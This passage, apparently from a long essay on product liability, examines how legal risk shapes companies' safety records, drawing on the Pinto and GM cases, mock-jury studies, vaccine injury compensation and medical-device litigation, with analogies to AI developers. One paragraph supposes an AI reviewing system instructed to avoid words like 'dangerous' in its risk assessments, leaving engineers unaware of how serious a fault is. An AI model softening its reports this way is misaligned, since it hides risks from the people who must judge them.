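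This doesn't show that the Pinto was safe. Ford agreed in 1978 to recall 1.5 million Pintos because their fuel tanks could catch fire in moderate-speed rear-end crashes, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Ford Pinto Fuel-Fed Fires*. But the memo's reputation shows that a company has little control over how people read its documents. Nine years after Schwartz's article, the psychologist Robert MacCoun still wrote in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Ford had used the analysis to reject an $11 change to each Pinto.

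A similar estimate was central to a case against General Motors. In 1973 an engineer named Edward Ivey calculated that preventing fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car to the company. Lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded the six $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told reporters that GM seemed to see people as numbers.

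Ivey had also valued a life at $200,000. Viscusi redid the calculation with $7 million, the usual estimate among economists at the time of the trial, and found that moving the tank would have been worth about $77 per car. The memo was therefore good evidence that General Motors had made a bad decision, and the jury had reason to hold it against the company. But we can't infer from the verdict what the jury would have done if General Motors had made the same decision without a calculation.

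Viscusi tested this with an experiment, first reported in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000). He gave 489 people eligible for jury service a short account of a fatal defect in a car's electrical system. The company had decided against a design fix that would have cost $40 million, or $400 per car, and prevented ten expected deaths. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Different groups read different accounts of how the company made its decision, and each person then said whether it should pay punitive damages and how much. Another 206 people took part in a follow-up, which supplied the last two rows of the table.

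| What the mock jurors read | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| The company did no analysis and thought any risk was small | 85% | $1 million |
| It did an analysis that valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| It valued each life at $3 million, as the federal regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did an analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
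| It did an analysis and explained how similar studies had improved its cars | 76% | $1 million |

The analysis barely changed whether people wanted to punish the company, but it greatly changed how much they would award. The company that followed the government's own method faced the largest awards. Viscusi suggests that jurors treated the $3 million figure as an anchor, a starting point they felt they had to exceed to make the company value safety more highly.

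Some of these jurors may have thought a life was worth more than the regulator's figure of $3 million, but that can't explain why a company that had done no analysis paid so much less for the same choice. The fix cost $4 million per life saved, so rejecting it was reasonable at $3 million but would look careless at the $9.1 million the Department of Transportation was using by 2015.

MacCoun accepts the results but questions the explanation. Viscusi thinks hindsight plays a part, because jurors compare a small cost per car with a person they know has died. But every group in the experiment knew about the deaths, so hindsight alone can't explain the differences between them. MacCoun suggests that many people may object to weighing lives against money at all, in which case better arithmetic wouldn't change their minds. MacCoun also warns that experiments like this can show that a bias exists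 but not how large it would be in a real trial, where jurors deliberate as a group.

*Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, by the legal scholar Neil Vidmar (2004), is more critical of the wider research programme behind the book that reprinted Viscusi's study. Exxon paid for much of that research and cited it in its own litigation. The mock trials were very short and left out things that real jurors hear, such as the defence's arguments and its proposed figure for damages. Viscusi's results partly support that criticism, since the company did best in the one version that properly explained the company's analysis.

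Punitive damages are also rare. Vidmar and Mary Rose found an average of about 23 awards a year in Florida's state courts from 1989 to 1998, and only about 7% were in product cases, or fewer than two a year. That is reassuring for a company thinking about its average lawsuit, but a general counsel who remembers the $4.8 billion verdict may be more concerned about the rare extreme award.

### Words that General Motors told staff to avoid

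In 2014 General Motors began recalling cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while someone was driving, cutting the power and sometimes disabling the airbags. The company attributed 13 deaths to the fault. Regulators fined it $35 million, the legal maximum, for failing to report the problem.

Their settlement with the company included a confidential memo, which Viscusi describes, on how employees should write about safety. It told them to stick to engineering results, facts and judgments, and listed words to avoid. The list included lurid words such as "deathtrap" and "Titanic", but also "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and even "safety". Another memo, for employees who drove company cars, gave "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" as an example of an unhelpful comment.

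General Motors staff had classed the ignition switch as a matter of customer "convenience". In 2005 an engineering manager estimated that changing it would cost 90 cents per car, plus $400,000 for machinery. In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, and it waited seven more years before issuing one. The 315-page report that it later commissioned mentions no study comparing the cost of a recall with the lives it might save. Viscusi later calculated that 13 deaths, the company's own count, came to $118 million at $9.1 million each, so a recall was worthwhile even on that count. By January 2015 the administrator of the company's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims.

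Viscusi thinks car companies stopped writing such analyses because juries had punished them for it. This is plausible, and the memos read as though somebody had lawsuits in mind, but he admits that nobody has established the link. Regulation is another possible explanation. A carmaker had to notify the government within five days of deciding that a safety defect existed, so employees had good reason to keep the word "defect" out of emails. Some of the managers' behaviour had little to do with records. Employees spoke of the "GM nod", when everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done and nobody intended to do it.

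AI developers could copy the word list more easily than the Pinto memo, since few of them publish calculations of dollars per life. An employee who would have written that a model "encourages overdoses" might instead write that it has "a medical tone issue". The employee may be trying to protect the company, but a manager ranking 50 issues before a launch will probably put that one near the bottom.

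### Findings that go through lawyers

A company can also try to keep its findings confidential. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and it can cover a technical consultant whom a lawyer hires to help give that advice. Work-product immunity protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others about how companies respond to cyberattacks. Lawyers now often run the whole response, although few are technical experts. One investigator recalled working under a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and knew nothing about the relevant security standards.

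To strengthen their claim to privilege, lawyers often tell the investigators of a cyberattack not to recommend improvements and limit their direct contact with the client's staff. They prefer investigators who don't already know the client's systems. They share the conclusions with as few employees as possible and often refuse to give insurers or regulators anything in writing. Increasingly, they ask for no final report. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes the study's finding that, even before an attack, lawyers tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses.

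Courts have contributed to this by limiting the privilege. Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021) describes a case in which a federal court in Washington ruled that a company had to disclose its reports on a cyberattack because the company had produced them in the ordinary course of business. The ruling makes sense as law, since otherwise a company could hide any engineering report by sending it through a lawyer. But a lawyer who can't be sure a report will stay confidential has a stronger reason to ask investigators not to write one.

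The study relied on interviews, so it can't measure how many later attacks a written report would have prevented, and it didn't compare liability rules. Still, it is the closest evidence here to the situation of an AI developer, whose technical staff also investigate software failures while lawyers prepare for a claim. If a company learns why its model gave dangerous advice but shares the explanation with only two lawyers and a consultant, it is likely to train the next model with the same fault.

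### How far this depends on American courts

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, which has broad discovery, civil juries and punitive damages. Where victims can't demand internal documents, the safety team's report stays inside the company whether liability is based on fault or defect. EU courts will be able to order some disclosure in product cases, but it will be narrower than American discovery.

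Replacing jurors with judges might change less than one would expect. MacCoun cites two studies that found hindsight bias among professional judges too, though judges may be less offended by a company that assigns a monetary value to a life.

Removing punitive damages would help more, because it would take away the part of the penalty that depends on what the company knew. Ramakrishnan considers their loss a serious drawback, since compensation alone can leave companies with too little reason to take care. In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, Viscusi compared American states with and without punitive damages and found no significant difference in accident rates, chemical spills or several other measures of risk. That comparison is weak evidence about products sold nationally. A carmaker or AI developer sells the same product in every state, so the threat of punitive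 damages in one state can affect the product's safety everywhere.

Even without juries or punitive damages, a defect rule would leave developers some reason to avoid creating records, because plaintiffs could still use them to prove causation and show that a safer design was feasible. This matters most when victims have no other evidence. A patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis after relying on an AI tool may have no case unless the developer measured how often the tool makes that mistake.

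### When missing records hurt the company

A company that writes nothing down also risks punitive damages. In Viscusi's experiment, 85% of the mock jurors wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. The earlier table assumed that a developer without reports never pays punitive damages, which now looks too generous. In the table's last row, written reports become cheaper again if punitive damages average more than about $183,000 for each victim who wins without a report.

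Negligence law also pushes developers to keep test results, because a developer without them can't easily prove that it tested carefully. Skipping a test can also help a victim prove causation. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Under this approach, a developer that skipped its drug-interaction tests would struggle to defend itself by arguing that nobody knows what the tests would have found.

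Under a defect rule, a company's incentive to keep records depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company must prove that its design's benefits outweigh the risks, as in *Barker*, it needs records of the alternatives it considered. If the victim must identify a better design, as under the Restatement (Third), the company is better off without such records. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but not for never creating it.

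Insurers may insist on records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim involving AI. Many breach lawyers tell investigators not to write such a report, but a company that needed the payment would probably have to provide one.

Courts can also examine the AI system itself. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts use a system's observable behaviour and built-in safeguards as evidence of how careful its makers were. A victim's expert could put the same 1,000 questions to the health assistant and count the dangerous answers. The company would then benefit less from missing records, provided the version that injured the user still exists.

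### Logs, messages and assessments that AI systems write

Liability probably discourages evaluation logs less than any other kind of record. Software produces them automatically, and developers need them to compare versions of a model. They would also be hard to keep confidential, because a court is likely to see routine tests as part of ordinary business. Liability is more likely to discourage the next step, when somebody has to write that 14 wrong answers in 1,000 are too many and that the launch should wait.

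Internal messages are easier to suppress. Staff can move an awkward conversation to a phone call with almost no effort, and the company loses little except a record of who raised a concern and when. A victim's lawyers want that information to support a claim for punitive damages, so a defect rule would change developers' behaviour least here.

Risk assessments by AI systems raise newer problems. A reviewing system can describe far more possible dangers than a human team would write down. If it lists 10,000 in a year and 20 of them later injure someone, plaintiffs' lawyers will show the jury only those 20 warnings. A court would also have to decide whether a company "knew" of a danger that the system had recorded but no employee had read about. Where the law imputes knowledge of the danger to the company, the answer would hardly affect compensation, but it could decide a claim for punitive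 damages.

A developer worried about this could instruct the reviewing system to avoid words like "dangerous". General Motors gave its employees a list of such words, but some presumably forgot to follow it. An AI system would follow the list far more consistently, so engineers reading its assessments might never learn how serious a fault was. A victim could also obtain the instruction through discovery, and the developer would find it hard to explain to a jury.

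## Evidence from childhood vaccines

In 1986 the US Congress removed most of vaccine makers' liability for side effects. If fear of lawsuits makes companies look for dangers, vaccine makers should have looked less after 1986. Their experience shows what happened to a product's price, its design and the search for its faults when liability fell sharply. It can't show whether fault-based or defect-based liability works better, because vaccine makers gained protection from negligence claims about a vaccine's design as well as from strict liability.

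### Lawsuits over the whole-cell pertussis vaccine

The DTP vaccine protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Until the 1990s, American children received a version made with whole killed pertussis bacteria, which often caused fever and occasionally convulsions. Whooping cough once killed about 4,000 Americans a year, most of them infants, before vaccination cut deaths to about 12 a year. As the disease became rare, parents worried more about the vaccine, and many blamed it for their children's disabilities.

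According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), families filed only nine product-liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

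Vaccine makers couldn't easily predict how courts would rule. Liability was a matter of state law, which meant potentially 51 different sets of rules, according to the National Academies' *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985). An earlier Restatement had exempted "unavoidably unsafe" products from strict liability if the maker prepared them properly and gave adequate warnings, and its main example was the rabies vaccine. But some courts applied the exemption to whole classes of products, while others made the maker show in each case that no safer design was possible. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) complained that two 1984 verdicts rested on the theory that American vaccine policy should have been different, and so made companies pay for a choice public health officials had endorsed.

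Some plaintiffs probably blamed the vaccine for harm it didn't cause. Later research traced some of these children's disabilities to a genetic form of epilepsy. When courts hold a maker liable for harm its product didn't cause, the maker can't reduce that liability by making the product safer, so it can only raise its price or leave the market.

Manning (1994), in *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines*, used the price gap between DTP and DT, a vaccine without the pertussis component, to estimate how much of DTP's price came from litigation. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) explains that the pertussis component adds almost nothing to the cost of production but attracted the lawsuits. In 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents, and the gap hardly changed until 1982. At its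 peak in 1986, the gap made up nearly 96% of the price of DTP.

This method counts the whole gap as a cost of liability. Some of it may have been extra profit, because a maker whose rivals have left can charge more. The lawsuits may have caused that profit too, but it isn't money the company expected to pay to victims.

Higher prices also reduced vaccination. Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines by about a million. Children who are not properly immunised can infect others, so this is an unusually concrete case of strict liability discouraging a product with large benefits for people other than its users.

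Lawsuits probably weren't the only reason that makers left. Danzon and Pereira studied exits from American vaccine markets and found support for another explanation, that high fixed costs and competition over price and quality leave room for only a few suppliers. Shortages also continued long after Congress acted. Two decades later, Salinsky and Werble (2006) were still examining regulation, production methods and market size as possible causes.

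### How the compensation programme works

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a fund for injured people and gave makers protection from lawsuits in return. A claim goes through these steps:

1. The family files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims. The opposing party is the Secretary of Health and Human Services, so the maker doesn't take part.
2. A special master, who decides the case without a jury, compares the injury with the Vaccine Injury Table. The table lists side effects for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they should appear.
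3. If the injury and its timing match the table, the family doesn't have to prove causation, and the government must pay unless it can show that something else was responsible. If they don't match, the family has to prove that the vaccine caused the injury. It never has to prove carelessness or a defect.
4. The fund pays for medical care, rehabilitation, special education and lost earnings. It pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It also pays the family's lawyers, even when a reasonable claim fails.
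5. The family can accept the result and give up its right to sue the maker, or reject it and go to court.

A tax on each dose pays for the fund. Philipson and colleagues report that Congress first set the tax at each vaccine's estimated liability cost, which was $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for DT. In the late 1990s the tax changed to a flat 75 cents for each disease that a vaccine prevents. The original tax made riskier vaccines more expensive, as strict liability would. Under the flat tax, a maker that halves its vaccine's side effects still pays the same amount. Neither tax was based on a maker's own record of injuries.

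The programme has been slower and more legalistic than this procedure suggests. The Act normally gives a special master 240 days to decide a petition, but Hannah Bruesewitz's parents waited from April 1995 to December 2002 for a decision. In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts* (2015), Engstrom used the programme's record to question proposals for similar medical malpractice courts, which supporters say would pay more people faster. According to Stanford News' *Federal program for vaccine-injured children is failing, Stanford scholar says*, she found that families need lawyers, often highly specialised ones, to have any chance of success.

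Reiss (2015) replied in *“A Dose of Reality” Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP* that these problems don't justify ending the programme. The payments support Reiss to some extent. Philipson and colleagues calculate an average of about $1 million per successful claim up to 2009, compared with about $420,000 for vaccine injury claims between 1980 and 1985 (both in 2008 dollars). They note that the injuries may have differed between the two periods. The average also leaves out the many claims that the programme dismissed, so it is little guide to how a family would fare if their child's injury isn't on the programme's injury table.

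### Which lawsuits survive

A family that rejects the programme's decision can still sue the maker, but only for some things.

| Claim against the maker | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| An error in making the vaccine | The family can sue |
| Inadequate warning | Generally barred if the maker followed federal rules and warned the family or its doctor, unless there is clear and convincing evidence of negligence, fraud or wrongful withholding of information |
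| Unsafe design, under either negligence or strict liability | Barred, as the Supreme Court held in 2011 |
| Punitive damages | Barred if the maker followed federal rules, unless it committed fraud, wrongfully withheld information or otherwise broke the law |

The rule on design defects was unclear for more than twenty years. Hannah Bruesewitz received a dose of Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992, when she was six months old. Her seizures began within a day, and she had more than 100 over the next month. After the special master rejected the claim, her parents sued in Pennsylvania, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective.

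The Act protects makers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a safer design was available. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that a maker could always avoid a side effect by selling a different vaccine, so "unavoidable" would have no effect on that reading. The majority held that the Act takes a vaccine's design as given and pre-empts all design-defect claims over its side effects. It also thought Congress had sensibly left the comparison of vaccine designs to federal experts, because a design with fewer side effects may prevent less disease.

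Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ginsburg, dissented, arguing that the ruling left a system with "only carrots and no sticks". She argued that no federal law requires manufacturers to improve their vaccines as science advances. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective, but not whether the company could reasonably have designed a better one. It can revoke the licence of an unsafe vaccine, but not of a safe one that could be better. Competition is also weak, because most childhood vaccines have only one or two manufacturers.

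Sotomayor also pointed out that families in the compensation programme don't have the discovery they would have in a civil court. Fewer of a company's internal documents therefore come to light, even if the fund pays every deserving claim in full. The exceptions in the Act partly make up for this, because a maker that hides what it knows can lose its protection from punitive damages and warning claims, but only if somebody finds out what it hid.

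### Prices and new vaccines after the Act

Lawsuits against DTP suppliers fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989, according to a Lederle executive quoted in the trade publication Pink Sheet. Even with the new tax, Lederle's vaccine cost 13% less than in 1986.

Philipson and colleagues followed prices until 1995. Excluding the tax and adjusted for inflation, the price of DTP fell by 34%, and the prices of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines fell by 22% to 31%. Prices of DT and oral polio vaccine, which had attracted fewer lawsuits, didn't fall. This pattern is good evidence that liability had raised prices.

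Their explanation is that liability has a different effect when a regulator already sets a minimum level of safety. If that minimum is at least as high as the level that makers would choose for fear of lawsuits, removing liability makes the product cheaper and no less safe. The same reasoning underlies the federal protection for approved medical devices. The reasoning assumes the regulator knows enough to set the right minimum, and it doesn't address Sotomayor's worry about improvements that nobody submits for approval.

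They estimate that the lower price of DTP increased the vaccine's total benefit to buyers and sellers by 11% in 1995. That figure is doubtful because it uses an estimate of how buyers respond to prescription drug prices. Every state requires the vaccine for children starting school, so parents probably respond less to its price.

Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) examines whether a more profitable vaccine market leads to more research. It covers the 1986 Act's protection from lawsuits, a 1991 federal recommendation that all infants receive hepatitis B vaccine, and a 1993 decision that Medicare would pay for flu vaccination. Finkelstein compared clinical trials for the diseases these policies affected with trials for other diseases, before and after each change. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in trials of new vaccines. Each extra dollar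 of expected annual revenue led to about 6 cents of extra investment.

The increase came late in the research process. An earlier version of the study, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, found no response in laboratory and animal research or in patents. Companies seem to have spent the money finishing vaccines they already knew how to make. Two of the three policies had nothing to do with liability, so the overall result mostly shows that vaccine makers respond to expected profit.

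The extra spending went on clinical trials, which are part of the search for faults. A company must test a vaccine on people before selling it in the United States, so a more profitable market automatically led to more safety testing. Higher profits from AI wouldn't have this effect unless the law or customers required developers to test before release.

### Who looked for side effects once liability fell

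The Act moved much of the work of finding vaccine problems to the government. It requires makers and healthcare providers to report side effects, and the government set up the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) in 1990 to collect the reports. Federal scientists also monitor vaccine safety using patient records from large healthcare organisations. VAERS reports can point to a possible problem, and researchers can use the patient records to check whether vaccinated children have it more often than others.

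Vaccine makers didn't stop reporting adverse events when their liability fell. Philipson and colleagues found that makers supplied 42% of VAERS reports, the largest share, while healthcare providers supplied 30%. One would expect this from a legal duty to report, but the share of reports doesn't measure how hard makers looked for problems that no doctor or patient had noticed.

The same researchers used VAERS to test whether vaccines had become more dangerous. Vaccines introduced before the compensation programme averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 children of the recommended age, while newer ones averaged 9.3. The difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is also weak because nobody had checked whether the vaccines caused the reported events, and because the two groups of vaccines prevent different diseases.

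DTaP, the vaccine that replaced DTP, had 8.4 reports per 100,000 children, compared with 4.4 for DTP, although Philipson and colleagues describe DTaP as the safer of the two. They appear to have divided the number of DTP reports by the number of all young children from 1990 to 2006, including many born after doctors had stopped using DTP, which would make its rate look too low. The study therefore gives no sign that safety got worse, but a moderate decline would probably not have shown up in its data.

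DTaP is better evidence on whether makers would improve a design when they have little fear of lawsuits. It contains purified parts of the pertussis bacterium instead of whole cells, and it causes fewer reactions. Japan had used a vaccine of this type since 1981, so American makers knew about a possible alternative during the worst years of litigation. They introduced DTaP for American children only in the 1990s, after lawsuits had declined.

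Liability may still have contributed. Testing takes years, and the lawsuits may have persuaded companies to start. Makers in the 1990s also couldn't be sure they were immune from design claims, since the Supreme Court didn't settle the question until 2011. But public bodies did much of the visible work. The Act required the health secretary to promote vaccines with fewer side effects, the National Institutes of Health sponsored large trials in Europe, and federal advisers then recommended the new vaccine for infants. Public programmes buy a large share of childhood vaccines, so that recommendation gave makers a strong commercial reason to switch.

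However, the new vaccine's protection fades faster than the old one's, which has contributed to the return of whooping cough. A jury looking at one disabled child might have found the old design defective without giving much weight to infants who would later catch the disease.

Surveillance worked faster with the first rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, which the FDA licensed in August 1998 to prevent a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials before approval, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. One of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants also developed it, so the difference could have been due to chance. By July 1999 VAERS had received 15 reports of the condition, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors suspend use of the vaccine. The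 maker withdrew it in October. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly one in 10,000.

No trial of that size could reliably have detected so small a risk, and neither a negligence rule nor a defect rule would have changed that. Officials found the problem within a year because doctors reported cases to one place and researchers could compare vaccinated with unvaccinated infants. The next rotavirus vaccine reached the United States in 2006, after a trial of about 70,000 infants, which was large enough to look for the same side effect.

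### A surveillance system under political pressure

A system that relies on officials to find problems also depends on who those officials are. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. founded an anti-vaccine group before he became health secretary in 2025. In his first year, he dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and chose replacements, many of whom shared his views. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* (October 2026) reports that the CDC cut the list of vaccines it recommends for all children in January 2026. In March, a federal court blocked key parts of the changes.

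In October 2026, Kennedy's department announced more efforts to find vaccine injuries. It opened a clinic to treat and study people who report health problems after vaccination, proposed paying doctors for reports to VAERS, and said it would require electronic health records to capture suspected side effects. Better records could help researchers find real injuries. But paying for reports will probably increase their number even if vaccines cause no more harm than before, so a rise would be easy to misread. The Jerusalem Post describes the measures as apparently part of Kennedy's decades-long effort to make people doubt vaccines.

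The compensation programme still operates and has awarded about $5 billion since 1988. Its table now lists 14 kinds of injury across 16 types of vaccine.

### What a similar scheme for AI would lack

Congress protected vaccine makers because it feared that the few remaining suppliers would leave and children would die of preventable diseases. AI developers would find it hard to make the same case, since lawsuits haven't driven any leading developer out of the market. Similar protection for AI developers would also lack three parts of the vaccine system.

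The first is that the FDA must approve a vaccine before it is sold. Vaccines go through several rounds of trials, the last of which usually involves more than 1,000 people, and the maker needs the FDA's permission to change the manufacturing process or the label. In the United States, a developer can release a general-purpose AI model without proving to a regulator that it is safe, and can change the model weeks later. Philipson and colleagues' argument for removing liability depends on a regulator having already checked the product, so it doesn't apply to these models.

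AI also has no public system for detecting harm as developed as the one for vaccines. Doctors know which vaccine a child received and when, and researchers can compare her records with those of other children. Most records of what AI models tell people belong to the developers. If Congress removed liability without requiring reporting and some independent access to those records, it would weaken one reason for developers to look for faults without giving anyone else the means to find them.

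Finally, nobody has a settled list of AI injuries, though a fund could handle a few of them. A serious bleed within days of an AI health assistant recommending ibuprofen to someone on a blood thinner could be listed, because doctors understand the cause and the saved conversation records the advice. Damage to a hospital's network by an AI agent would be much harder to list in advance, since it could take many forms and an ordinary hacker could cause the same damage. Victims of such injuries would have to prove causation case by case, which is where families in the vaccine programme most need lawyers.

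## Evidence from medical devices and implants

The threat of lawsuits over medical devices has risen suddenly in some markets and fallen in others, so researchers can compare affected companies with similar companies that weren't affected. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who also wrote the study of malpractice reforms, have published two studies of this kind, one on companies that supplied materials for implants and the other on companies that make devices.

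### How lawsuits over a jaw implant reached DuPont

Makers of artificial joints and heart valves buy polymers, such as plastics and silicone, from chemical companies that sell the same materials to many other industries. Until the early 1990s, big suppliers such as DuPont sold freely to implant makers. They warned that the materials weren't made for medical use and that the buyer had to judge whether an implant was safe. American law gave these suppliers some protection, because a company that sells a sound general-purpose material isn't normally liable for what a buyer makes from it.

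Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. The FDA approved its implant in 1983, and surgeons liked it. Several years later they noticed that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. In total, 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, compared with the few thousand dollars in total revenue it had received from the jaw implants.

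Patients were also suing the suppliers of silicone for breast implants. In a January 1993 letter, reprinted in the online appendix to Galasso and Luo's first study, DuPont told its customers that it could no longer justify unrestricted sales to implant makers because of "unpredictable and excessive costs". DuPont planned to stop supplying makers of permanent implants within about a year. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Companies that made pacemakers and heart valves therefore lost suppliers because of an unrelated jaw implant.

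Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, examine what this did to research. Their 2019 draft explains the suppliers' decision with a simple model. Suppose a unit of material is worth between 0 and 1 to different implant makers, after their own development costs, with values spread evenly over that range. The material costs nothing to produce, but each unit sold brings the supplier expected legal costs of l. The supplier's most profitable price is

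p = (1 + l) / 2

and the share of implant makers that still buy is (1 − l)/2. Half of them buy if l is 0, and a quarter buy if l is 0.5. Once l reaches 1, no price that an implant maker would pay covers the legal costs, so the supplier leaves. If its other markets are 99 times as large, leaving costs it only 1% of its profit. The model therefore predicts that innovation will fall sharply among implant makers and barely change at the supplier.

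### The fall in implant research

To test this, Galasso and Luo used American medical-device patents filed from 1985 to 1995. The patent office sorts patents into narrow technical subclasses, 2,696 of them in this sample. Galasso and Luo used a program to search the patents for words describing implants, and counted a subclass as an implant subclass if at least 80% of its patents matched. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose makers had other reasons to stop inventing. They compared the change in patenting after 1990 in implant subclasses with the change in other groups.

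| Comparison | What it checks | Result for implants after 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Other medical devices | The basic effect | 0.56 fewer patents per subclass each year, a fall of 36% |
| The same, without companies that patented both kinds of device | Whether companies simply moved their research elsewhere | 0.46 fewer |
| Drugs | Whether other devices were a misleading comparison | A similar fall |
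| Patents by foreign companies | Whether patients' fears or lawsuits against implant makers explain the fall | American companies' patents fell by 0.34 more than foreign companies' |
| FDA applications for other high-risk devices | Whether the fall also reached products close to sale | About 50% fewer applications |

The two groups of devices had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap between them widened until 1995 as more suppliers withdrew. The result seems to have changed little between the draft and publication. The published article's appendix reports falls of 0.43 to 0.61 patents a year under various definitions and samples, compared with 0.56 in the draft.

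The comparison with foreign companies is the most persuasive. These companies also sold implants in the United States, so they faced the same courts and worried patients, but they could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad. Galasso and Luo also found no significant drop in the number of hospital procedures that used implants. They accept that other causes may have contributed.

Implant patenting fell at companies of all sizes, though less at the six largest, and the drop included both valuable and minor patents. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall, even at DuPont, so research shrank at the implant makers that bought the polymers but not at the suppliers that were sued.

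Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $11.9 billion a year for four common types of implant, or $4.1 billion if fewer hospitals would have adopted them. These figures are rough because they rely on the value of devices from about twenty years later and don't fully count the injuries patients avoided when some bad implants never reached them. Bad implants can look like progress at first, as Vitek's did.

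### Congress exempts material suppliers

In August 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets suppliers of raw materials and bulk components for implants ask a court to dismiss them from a case early. The Act doesn't protect a supplier that helped design, test or produce the implant, or one whose material was dangerous or defective. The implant maker remains liable. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases and won all of them.

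Four or five years after the Act, implant patenting by American companies had returned to its old level relative to other devices. It didn't rise above that level, which suggests that companies had abandoned the missing research rather than postponed it. The evidence that the Act caused the recovery is weaker, because device makers had also found other materials and promised to cover their suppliers' legal costs.

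DuPont's experience is little evidence of whether negligence or a defect rule is better, because no jury found it liable under either. It paid to defend itself against claims that failed. A switch from defect to negligence wouldn't have spared it that expense, since patients could still have alleged that it was careless to sell to Vitek. The 1998 Act addressed the problem more directly by letting courts quickly dismiss hopeless claims against suppliers.

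### Companies that waited for lawsuits to end

The second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2024), looks at lawsuits against the makers themselves. It followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and counted cases of multidistrict litigation, a procedure that sends similar federal lawsuits from around the country to one judge before trial. It found 37, which contained 215,483 individual claims against 16 of the companies. The claims concerned only 28 of 2,089 device categories. These figures come from the working paper and may differ slightly from those in the version published in 2026.

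The data show whether each company applied to the FDA to sell a new device in each category and year. In categories that faced litigation at some point, companies applied in 37% of the years without litigation. During litigation, the likelihood that a defendant applied fell by about 15 percentage points, or roughly 40%. Litigation typically lasted about seven years, and applications returned to their earlier level in about the second year after it ended. Other companies selling the same kind of device also applied less often, but the drop was less than half as large. Defendants did not apply less often in other categories, even closely related ones.

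A company might stop developing a failing product even if nobody sues, so Galasso and Luo accounted for injury reports and recalls, and the fall remained. When they compared each litigated product with the same company's most similar devices in the same year, the fall shrank to about 10 percentage points and the statistical evidence weakened. The 40% figure may therefore be somewhat high.

Applications dropped soon after the litigation began and stayed low until it was over, however long it lasted. This suggests that companies weren't just taking time to design something safer, since applications should then have picked up during the longer lawsuits. Galasso and Luo suspect that companies feared a redesign would be used as evidence against the old product, and people in the industry told them the same. Rule 407 gives only patchy protection for later repairs, so it may not have reassured companies.

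This is the closest thing to direct evidence that companies delay safer products for fear of creating evidence against themselves, but it isn't conclusive. Companies may also wait because a trial will show them what courts and regulators expect of the next design, which would produce the same pattern. Whether the company won or lost made no clear difference, but few cases ended in a clear win or loss, so a moderate difference would have been hard to detect.

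### Were the later devices safer?

The companies patented at least as much while patients were suing them, and possibly more. Galasso and Luo classed 6.6% of the companies' device patents as related to safety, based on words such as "safe" and "failure". In the technologies under litigation, that share rose by 1.7 percentage points during the lawsuits, then returned to normal. Defendants apparently put more effort into safety research while sending fewer new products to the FDA, so some improvements probably existed for years before anyone could buy them.

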